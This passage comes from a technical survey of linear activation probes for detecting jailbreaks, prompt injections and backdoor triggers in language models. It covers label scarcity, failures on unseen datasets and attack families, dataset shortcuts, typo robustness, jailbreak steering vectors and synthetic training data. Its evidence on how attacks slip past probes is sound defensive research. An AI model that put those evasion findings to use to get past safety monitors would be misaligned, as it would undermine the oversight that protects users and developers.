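
Wrong labels have a similar effect. The reviewers' collection contains 1,000 real anomalies and 10,000 generic inputs mislabelled as anomalous, so its average lies only an eleventh of the way from the generic average to the true anomalous one. If the mistakes are random, a direction fitted to this collection is about as accurate as one fitted to 90 correctly labelled anomalies.

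### Perfect accuracy on the training data

The probe's accuracy on its training prompts does not reveal any of these errors. When there are fewer training prompts than coordinates, some set of weights will nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random.

DiffMean's training scores are also misleading, even though it doesn't search for a perfect separation. With ten training anomalies in the example above, those ten average 426, while new anomalies average 16 and generic prompts 0. Scores on new prompts have a standard deviation of about 21, so the training anomalies average about 20 standard deviations above generic prompts, and new anomalies less than one. The training scores are so high because each training anomaly helped determine the direction used to score it.

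The developer therefore needs to keep some labelled anomalies for testing, and small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. A probe that catches all ten of its test anomalies could still have a true TPR as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 100 out of 100, the lower limit is 97%.

Tuning the probe requires labels as well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, fitted probes to between 2 and 1,024 examples and had to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty differently at each size:

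| Labelled examples, both classes together | How they chose the settings |
|---|---|
| More than 128 | Hold out 20% of the examples |
| 13 to 128 | Split the examples into six parts and hold out each part in turn |
| 4 to 12 | Hold out two examples at a time |
| 2 or 3 | Use whatever scores best on the training examples |

With two or three examples, the choice of probe settings is close to arbitrary, since almost any setting will score perfectly. Kantamneni and colleagues could still measure how well such probes worked because their test sets had 1,945 examples on average, but a developer who has found only three attacks has no comparable test set.

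### Ten prompts with a trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan illustrate their objection with "trojan5", the poisoned model from their earlier comparison of harmful and harmless prompts. The model refuses harmful requests unless a secret trigger appears. For each prompt, they recorded the activations after every layer just before the model began its answer and joined them into one vector.

They then applied PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using labels. The data always included 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts without the trigger. The first two PCA directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when they added 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when they added only ten.

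The failure occurs because a small group of triggered prompts adds little to the variance. If a group makes up a share p of the data and its mean is a distance δ from the mean of the rest, this difference adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance. That is 0.22δ² for 313 triggered prompts out of 939, but about 14 times less, 0.015δ², for ten out of 636. With only ten, the main PCA directions capture other differences between the prompts, including whether they are harmful.

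This experiment shows that PCA needs many anomalies in its data, but it doesn't show that a supervised probe does. DiffMean would use the ten labels directly, so the trigger's effect would not have to be larger than every other source of variation. Zhong and Raghunathan did not fit a supervised probe because a defender in their scenario has no labelled triggers. A defender who had ten triggered prompts could also compare them, spot the repeated phrase and search for it in the text.

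Backdoor triggers seem to be detectable in activations once labelled examples exist. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on labelled normal and abnormal inputs, using measures of how strongly neurons in selected layers respond and how many respond. Average accuracy was 97.43% for jailbreaks and 91.96% for backdoors. The main obstacle to detecting an unknown backdoor is therefore getting the first labels, which is why Zhong and Raghunathan examine changes in the model's weights instead.

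### Rare in testing or rare in training

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite the unbalanced test in *AxBench*, the benchmark of 500 concepts described earlier. *AxBench* first used test sets in which half the texts contained the concept, then added 3,600 texts without it, so that only about 1% contained it. The table gives F1 scores at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to represent each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands.

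| Method | Half of test texts positive | About 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.921 | 0.750 |
| Logistic regression | 0.908 | 0.728 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.702 | 0.239 |
| PCA | 0.695 | 0.038 |

The drop in the last two rows doesn't measure the effect of having few labels, because only the test data became unbalanced. DiffMean and logistic regression still learned from 72 positive and 72 negative texts per concept. Zhong and Raghunathan nevertheless cite these rows as evidence that such methods struggle when anomalies are rare.

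Much of the drop in F1 comes from the base-rate problem described in the previous section. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has an F1 score of 0.90 when half the inputs are positive, but the same detector scores 0.15 when only 1% are. The supervised methods' scores in *AxBench* fell less, partly because the researchers chose a new threshold for the unbalanced data.

Supervised probes with 72 positive examples still had F1 scores above 0.7 when positives were rare, which is fairly encouraging. However, a concept in these machine-written texts is probably easier to detect than a disguised attack.

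### A few anomalies and plenty of generic inputs

A more direct test is to reduce the number of positive training examples while keeping the negative ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) did this for detecting spam in the Enron email collection, using activations from Gemma-2-9B, and for detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it knows. The paper compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same number of positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

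When ordinary examples far outnumber anomalies, a probe can achieve a low loss by classifying everything as ordinary. Tyagi and Heimersheim prevented this in their linear probes by giving each class equal total weight in the loss. With ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counts 175 times as much as an ordinary one.

The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes. In the last row, the probes were trained on emails and tested on detecting spam in text messages.

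| Test data | 1–10 positives: AUROC | 1–10 positives: TPR at 1% FPR | 50–150 positives: AUROC | 50–150 positives: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The AUROC gains are consistent with the DiffMean calculation, in which extra generic data can remove up to half of the error variance. This helps most when there are few anomalies and the error is large. With 100 anomalies, the extra data would still help a lot in the invented example, but the AUROC gain here had almost vanished. One likely reason is that the real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions. The results on text messages show that extra negatives of one kind don't necessarily help on data of another kind.

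Probes on larger models also tended to need fewer positives. Across Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the trend was strongest with ten positives or fewer, although probes on some smaller models did better than those on larger ones.

These results are the best evidence against a general claim that supervised probes need a lot of anomalous data. But the tasks were easier than detecting jailbreaks. Tyagi and Heimersheim call spam a relatively simple concept for modern models. They also kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when asked directly, and only the MASK questions that it could answer correctly. A similar filter for jailbreaks would remove every attack that the model doesn't classify as harmful when asked, and those are the attacks for which a detector is most useful.

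Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could reduce the number of labels needed. An SAE has already sorted activations into features, so a probe might need only a few examples to pick out the relevant ones. They used 113 datasets, ranging from front-page headlines to toxic messages and spam, and varied three conditions separately:

- the number of training examples, from 2 to 1,024
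- the share of positives, from 5% to 95%
- the share of wrong labels, from 0% to 50%

In the first two tests, the researchers used whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small networks, did best on validation data. Adding SAE-based probes to the choices gave no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size or class balance. With wrong labels, the researchers could not trust the validation data, so they compared one SAE-based probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

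Real traffic is more severe than any of these conditions. The most unbalanced setting had one positive in 20, while real traffic might have one in 10,000. The wrong labels were also random, but human reviewers are likely to repeat the same mistake, for instance by marking every question about poisons as harmful. A probe would learn such a mistake as part of what it should detect.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used probes to check labels. In a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the original labels. A logistic regression trained on the original labels classified some sentences marked as grammatical as ungrammatical, and most of these turned out to be ungrammatical. A developer could review such disagreements first instead of rechecking every label.

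### When a few dozen labels seem to be enough

In several experiments, probes classified harmful inputs with high accuracy after training on very few labels. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed learning curves in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*. They trained penalised linear classifiers on the activations of small models, using 5 to 3,000 labelled examples. For harmful content, a probe on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an F1 score of 0.82 after five examples and 0.87 after 15. GPT-4o scored 0.82 with no training examples. The highest score with more data was 0.95.

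Detecting prompt injections took more labels, and the number depended heavily on the layer. A probe on the middle layer needed 55 examples to beat GPT-4o's score of 0.92, while probes on the first and last layers needed 900 and 1,000. A developer with few labels would therefore benefit a lot from choosing the right layer, but would have little data for comparing layers.

The harmful-content test was easier than it sounds. All the safe prompts were real users' messages from one collection, and all the unsafe ones came from another, which deliberately excluded prompts modified to get past filters. A classifier could score well by learning to tell the two collections apart. The training and test prompts came from the same two collections, so the test could not reveal this shortcut.

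A summary score can look good even when some categories have no labelled examples. In the same study, a probe with 35 examples scored 0.45 on 66 content categories, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.44, even though 35 examples can't cover 66 categories. Half of the data belonged to the category "safe", so the probe could have achieved most of its score there while recognising few kinds of harm.

Small test sets make other results hard to interpret. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, with ten harmful and ten harmless prompts per probe, and reported high accuracy on held-out data. It held out 10% of the data, which is two prompts per probe if the split was by prompt.

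There is better evidence that a few dozen labels can be enough to detect a known jailbreak method. *JBShield* (2025), a detector that compares a prompt's activations with reference directions, uses 30 benign, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts for each method. Its average accuracy was 0.95 across nine methods and five models. Prompts made by the same method have much in common, which may be why 30 are enough. But covering all nine methods took 270 jailbreak prompts, and the developer had to know each method in advance. Half the test prompts were benign, so with an accuracy of 0.95 the FPR could be as high as 10%.

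Many datasets also make the task easy because certain words give the label away. Wang and colleagues found that classifiers that only count short word sequences did about as well as probes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports the same problem in many existing datasets, where probes reach the highest possible score with few labels. To make the task harder, the paper uses pairs of requests written by Claude, one harmful and one harmless, that share as many words as possible. For jailbreaks, both requests go inside the same wrapper, so the wrapper can't reveal the label. Some wrappers also encode the request, which hides the words that differ. The paper introduces six such datasets with up to a million labels each, and separate test sets of 36,000 examples.

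Adding more labels of the same kind may not help with the hardest prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) trained probes on 100 and on 1,000 examples per class. Both sets of probes were accurate on ordinary and malicious prompts but did badly on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. The paper concludes that a small sample is enough to capture how a model represents safety. A more cautious reading is that 100 examples per class were enough to learn whatever distinguished the two classes, and that adding 900 similar ones did not help the probes recognise harmless questions that sound dangerous.

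## Attacks and datasets missing from the training labels

A developer can collect thousands of labelled attacks that cover only a few kinds. To see how a probe handles other kinds, researchers train it on some datasets or attack families and test it on one they left out. Probes do much worse on these tests than on ordinary ones, and some flag harmful requests less often than harmless ones.

### How a probe can rank attacks below ordinary prompts

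In the earlier two-coordinate example, generic prompts average (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The developer has labels for one attack family, centred at (2, 1), and discriminant analysis gives the probe w = (0.5, 4). Now a new family appears with the same spread but centred at (0, −1). Its average score is

0.5 × 0 + 4 × (−1) = −4

Generic prompts still average 0, so the separation is −4/√5 = −1.79 and the AUROC is Φ(−1.79/√2) = 0.10. This means a random new attack scores below a random generic prompt nine times out of ten. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe detects about two of these attacks in 100,000. More labels from the original family would only make the estimate of the same direction more precise.

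A probe fitted to labelled examples of the new family would detect it with an AUROC of 0.92, but no single direction works well for both families. The best compromise is w = (1, −1), which gives an AUROC of 0.63 for each, and any change that improves detection of one family worsens detection of the other. To detect both well, the developer would need two probes or a small network, fitted to labelled examples from both families.

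### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden instructions. He trained logistic regression probes on activations at the last token of the user's message.

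Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets and holds out a random fifth of the prompts, so the training data includes prompts similar to every test prompt. Fomin compared this with a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which the probe trains on all the datasets except one and is tested on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. It fell by 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, and by 15.4 and 16.5 points on two small Qwen models.

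Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison on Llama. The second column gives accuracy when the training data includes other prompts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
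| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The size of the loss is hard to predict. It is 25 points for one dataset and about one point for another. Detection also varies by model. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

Some of the loss comes from the threshold. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the Llama probe caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when that dataset was left out of training. In a similar test on the same model, David and Fomin found an AUROC of 0.81 for HarmBench, so their probe still ranked most of those requests above harmless prompts. The overall AUROC of 0.912 also pools scores from a different probe for each dataset left out. If some of those probes give generally higher scores than others, the pooled figure will understate how well each probe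 ranks prompts.

On Llama, a small neural network had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, well below the 0.912 of the less flexible linear probe. However, networks did slightly better than linear probes when Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested them on the same collection.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, comparing five probe designs, including attention pooling and Google's MultiMax. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation. When one dataset was left out of training, AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92 across the five designs, and results varied widely depending on which dataset was left out. The two collections differ too much to show what the additional datasets contributed, but training on 28 datasets was clearly not enough to prevent the drop in AUROC on an unseen one.

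Probes can still be useful under these conditions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the Llama probe with a stricter cutoff caught 60% of jailbreaks from datasets it had not trained on and wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 29% and wrongly flagged 3.0%. LlamaGuard did better on plain harmful requests, which it was built to detect, catching 97% to the probe's 65%.

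### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five others contain only harmless ones. A probe can therefore get many labels right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Emails from the Enron collection, for example, have a recognisable format and are always harmless. Llama's activations contain plenty of information for this, since a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from them 89% of the time, and from the features of a sparse autoencoder 97% of the time.

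Fomin used those features to look for shortcuts, which are features that help the probe only because of a particular dataset. He compared each feature's weight w_j in a probe trained on everything with its weight w_j^(−i) in a probe trained without dataset i:

retention = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature that indicates attacks in general should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is missing, so its retention should be near 1. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The percentage depends on the cutoff, with 0.3 giving 14% and 0.7 giving 56%.

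Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama would have passed a simpler check, because they were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

However, these shortcuts may not explain the drop in performance, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Datasets with only one label do not fully explain the drop either, since it was 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both harmful and harmless prompts.

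Fomin had clearer results from removing whole directions. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points on average, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of email attacks, and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset thus seems to help detect attacks too, which makes it hard to remove without harming detection. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in total, including reweighting the training prompts and training the classifier to ignore the dataset. None raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

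A simple way to check for this problem is to test whether a probe separates two harmless collections. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the middle-layer probe that separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 also separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.79. Since both collections were harmless, the probe's score must depend partly on topic or style. So a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary instructions flagged 26% of a benchmark's harmless prompts, which were written as counterparts to harmful ones.

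### Phrasing and alarming words

Wang and colleagues used a harder test, training each probe on only one malicious and one harmless dataset. The malicious prompts came from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. They then tested the probes on harmless prompts from Dolly and on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table shows three of their seven models.

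| Model | Malicious training data | Accuracy on the same datasets | Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
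| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Across the seven models and two training sets, nine of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless prompts. This matches the reversed ranking in the two-coordinate example, at least at the threshold used.

Grammar may explain much of this result. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands such as "Write a tutorial". A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could do very well by classifying questions as harmful and commands as harmless, but would then miss most of HarmBench. This would fit the researchers' earlier experiment, in which probes flagged a question about making bread because it was phrased like one about making a bomb.

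Individual words also affect what probes flag. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process.

Their conclusion that probes mainly learn superficial patterns may be too strong as a general claim. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes with classifiers that use only a prompt's words. The probes were clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, so they must detect something else too. But much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

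More varied training data also seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes detected at most 29% of HarmBench after training on one malicious dataset, while the probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* detected 43% after training on many. The two studies differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.

Probes for prompt injection have a similar weakness. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, the median AUROC across six models was 0.99 in the standard evaluation. It fell to 0.87 when the researchers compared each attack with its "clean twin", a matching conversation without the attack. The probes had partly learned which conversations tended to contain attacks. This happened even in applications in the training data, so a test on familiar data can reveal a shortcut if the harmless examples are similar enough to the attacks.

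### Typing errors

Typing errors can also make a probe miss malicious prompts, even when the prompts come from datasets it was trained on. David and colleagues added errors to such prompts. They mistyped two words using neighbouring keys, misplaced a capital letter and changed the final punctuation, altering an average of 3.3 characters per prompt. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe at the last token caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without the errors and 85.4% with them, although its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

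A typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, but ten tokens later the change was less than 15% as large. Errors near the end of the message therefore harm a last-token probe most. Replacing the final question mark with a slash rotated the activation at the end of the message by 26°, compared with an average of 35° between two unrelated prompts.

Adding similar errors to the training data reduced the loss from 12.0 points to 3.7. Appending a short fixed text and reading the activation after that text reduced the loss to 0.6 points, and averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced it to 0.9. None of these methods required new kinds of attack in the training data.

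Errors spread through the whole prompt reduced performance more. With a typo in every second word, the last-token probe lost 6.9 points, the average over 16 tokens lost 4.5, and a small network that averaged over the entire message lost 16.8. That network had lost only 0.3 points when the errors were concentrated near the end.

Ordinary users make errors of this kind by accident. Attackers who optimise their prompts against a probe can often defeat it completely.

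### Leaving out one attack method

Kirch and colleagues left out attack methods rather than datasets, because different datasets may contain the same kinds of attack and one dataset may contain many kinds. They took the ten most successful of their 35 methods, trained probes on nine, and tested them on the tenth. When the training data included every method, accuracy was above 80% on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Probes on the Mistral model did consistently better, perhaps because that model had no safety training for the attacks to overcome.

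But these probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, and every prompt in the experiment contained a harmful request. A role-play script and a strange spelling may succeed for different reasons and still both look unlike an ordinary prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence that no single feature explains why jailbreaks work, but weaker evidence about whether a probe can recognise a new method as an attack.

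Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, trained jailbreak detectors on one of four datasets at a time and tested them on each of the other three. They used a separate text encoder, not a chat model's activations, so the results apply to probes only by analogy. Their linear classifier had a mean AUROC of 0.76 across the 12 train-test pairs, ranging from 0.60 to 0.98. The two highest scores came from training on one of two datasets that share some prompts and testing on the other. Without those two scores, the mean is 0.72.

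False alarms were an even bigger problem. With thresholds chosen on validation prompts from the training dataset, the classifier wrongly flagged an average of 47% of harmless inputs in the other datasets. Some of the failures may come from differences in what the labels mean. One of the four datasets labels pairs of questions and answers, so the same question can be safe or unsafe depending on the answer.

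### Evidence for a shared direction

Other experiments suggest that different attacks have more in common. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four chat models. For each type that worked well, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average activation of the jailbreak prompts minus the average activation of the same requests without the jailbreak:

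v = μ_jailbreak − μ_plain

All the vectors had positive cosine similarities with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The vectors included one from GCG, which adds strings of apparent nonsense to a request.

They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it responded to jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including many of other types. Average success fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left success at 57% to 71%. When they instead added jailbreak vectors to the activations during plain harmful requests, the models answered 27% to 93% of the requests, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

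These results are strong evidence that the jailbreaks share something that affects the model's behaviour. But when Ball and colleagues plotted how each jailbreak changed the activations, they also found clear differences, with each type forming its own cluster.

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction shared across kinds of harm instead of jailbreak methods. Their paper, *Death by a Thousand Directions*, is the study of 55 harm categories mentioned in the previous section. They put the weights of the 55 probes into one matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that best account for all the probes together. A single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the weights in all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

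The comparison data may have produced much of this agreement. Every probe compared harmful questions from one collection with ten harmless prompts from Alpaca. The direction for category k can be written as

w_k = d + u_k

where d is the difference common to all categories and u_k is specific to one. If the specific parts average out to zero, a single direction accounts for 95% of the total when the squared length of d is 19 times the average squared length of the u_k. But d contains every difference between the two collections, including phrasing and typical length, as well as harmfulness. A useful control would compare 55 harmless topics from a single source with the same ten Alpaca prompts. If one direction dominated there too, the result would say little about harm.

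The probes' other results also suggest caution. The words that scored highest on the weapons probe included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The probes averaged 65% accuracy on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems, and those on the residual stream averaged 60%. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, these were still highly accurate, so harmfulness is not confined to one direction.

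Like Ball and colleagues, they found that steering with the shared direction could change the model's behaviour. It reduced the success rate of the AutoDAN jailbreak from 94% to 50%.

### How much a shared component helps a probe

The two sets of results are mostly compatible, because a direction that works for changing behaviour may not work for detecting attacks. To stop a jailbreak, researchers can subtract a large vector at every token, so a partial overlap with the relevant direction may be enough. A detector can't compensate for a partial overlap in this way and has to separate attacks from generic prompts using whatever difference already exists.

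Suppose that activations vary equally in all directions and that a probe fitted to any one attack family detects that family with an AUROC of 0.95. Suppose also that the directions for any two families have a cosine of c. If the developer averages the directions of k families, the cosine between that average and the direction for a new family is

c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

The probe's separation on the new family equals its separation on a known family multiplied by this cosine. The table uses c = 0.5, in the middle of the range Ball and colleagues found.

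| Labelled families | Cosine with new family | AUROC on new family | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 23% |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.88 | 25% |
| The new family itself | 1.00 | 0.95 | 50% |

A probe can therefore detect new attacks poorly even when attack families share a substantial component. Labelling more families helps at first, because the features peculiar to each family average out. After that, the remaining gap comes from features peculiar to the new family, which the probe cannot learn from labels on other families.

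Attacks from different sources have more in common in some models than in others. David and Fomin tested a direction on attacks from a source left out of its training data, without adding their classification instruction. The AUROC was 0.74 on Gemma, 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen.

The cosine between two probe directions is only a rough guide to how well a probe will transfer when activations vary more in some directions than in others. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that further training rotated a model's harmfulness direction by up to 35°, yet probes from the original model had a similar AUROC on the further-trained models.

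There is another reason not to apply the cosines from Ball and colleagues directly to detection. Their vectors compare jailbreaks with plain harmful requests, while a detector compares them with generic prompts. The two differences are related by

μ_jailbreak − μ_generic = (μ_plain − μ_generic) + (μ_jailbreak − μ_plain)

A probe trained on plain harmful requests learns the first term on the right, and the second term is a jailbreak vector. Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks made activations at the end of the instruction less similar to the harmfulness direction in most of the models they tested. The second term therefore partly cancels the first for many types of jailbreak. A probe trained only on plain requests could miss jailbreaks because of the component they share. Labelled examples from a few jailbreak families would let the developer fit a probe that uses this component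 to detect new families.

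## Producing labelled anomalies: synthetic prompts, labels from larger models and contrast pairs

A developer who has few labelled attacks can have a language model write more, as long as someone can describe the harm. Labelling each example takes almost no work, because the developer chooses the label before the model writes the text. Anthropic published its first probes trained this way in 2025, and by June 2026 a probe was screening all traffic to its Claude Fable 5 model for cyberattacks.

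### From written rules to labelled prompts

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's pipeline, which starts from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Their chemical-weapons example permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and restricts acquiring or purifying certain chemicals. They call the permitted list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

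The pipeline then turns the constitution into training data in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse harmful requests, writes queries that cover the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each query, and another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Transformations translate the text, paraphrase it, put it into known jailbreak templates, or do several of these at once. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
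4. The helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including very long ones and ones spread over several messages.
5. The developers add a pool of harmless queries, which Anthropic collected from contractors and not from its users.

Sharma and colleagues used this data to fine-tune language models as classifiers. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. They note that the same labels can be used to train linear probes.

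*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a more systematic version for chemical weapons. A language model splits the constitution into single rules and invents expert and amateur personas. The pipeline combines each rule and persona with a situation, such as a role-play or an appeal to authority, and generates one harmful and one harmless query for every combination. With 100 rules, 50 personas and 20 situations, this would produce 200,000 labelled queries. But they would be equivalent to far fewer independent examples, because each rule would be used for 1,000 of the harmful queries.

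### Anthropic's first synthetic probes

Cunningham and colleagues trained their bioweapon probes on an early version of Anthropic's data. Claude 3.5 models wrote all roughly 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The restricted category included attempts to teach the model a new cipher.

Using the same models to write both halves avoids a problem from the previous section, where a probe could predict the label by recognising which collection a prompt came from. The developer still has to transform both halves in the same way, because if only the harmful prompts were in Zulu, the probe could learn to flag Zulu.

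The test set was less artificial than the training set. It contained about 4,000 disguised questions about dangerous biology, some using transformations absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts from human red-teamers, people invited to try to break a system's safeguards. Two of the three kinds of probe matched or slightly beat the small dedicated classifier mentioned earlier, which needs 2% of the guarded model's compute. One took an exponential moving average of token scores, and the other read the activation after an added question about biological harm. The third, which averaged over the whole prompt, did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which needs 0.6% of the guarded model's compute.

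Cunningham and colleagues also built a detector by retraining only the last layer of the guarded model. It worked slightly better than a separate classifier that needs 25% of the model's compute. On held-out synthetic prompts, however, it had about the same loss as much smaller classifiers that did far worse on the test set. A developer comparing detectors by their loss on synthetic data could easily pick the wrong one.

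The red-teamers made these attacks on Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes, which read the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues say that red-teamers would have to attack the detectors directly before anyone could rely on them.

### One label for a whole exchange

A prompt can look harmless until the model starts to answer it. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore read the user's prompt together with the answer so far. Their results don't show how well a probe would do with the prompt alone.

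Each training exchange has a single label, which doesn't show where the harm begins, but the probe has to score every token so that the system can stop an answer partway through. Suppose two exchanges start with the same chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to discuss weapons. If every token took the label of its exchange, training would push the probe's score for the shared lesson towards 0.5, even though the lesson is harmless.

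The Anthropic team made two changes to the training loss. First, they average the token scores over a sliding window:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ z_(t−k), summing over k = 0, …, M − 1

Here z_t is the linear probe's score at token t, computed from the activations of all layers joined together, and M is 16. A single odd token then has limited influence. Second, they give high-scoring windows more weight in the loss:

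L = Σ_t a_t · CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(z̄_j/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss for one prediction, y is the label of the whole exchange, and τ is a temperature, set to 1. This resembles the softmax pooling described earlier, but it weights the losses at different positions instead of the scores, so the probe still gives a separate prediction at each token.

An invented exchange with three windows, scoring −4, −4 and 3, shows the effect:

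| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

One high-scoring window is enough for a low loss on a harmful exchange, and treating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. The same window triples the loss if the exchange is harmless. This suits a system in which one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

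In use, the probe replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, because it then has to store only one number between tokens.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. When the probe read activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers. Removing either the window or the weighting also made the probe worse. The full probe beat the smaller of two language-model classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

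### Labels from a larger classifier

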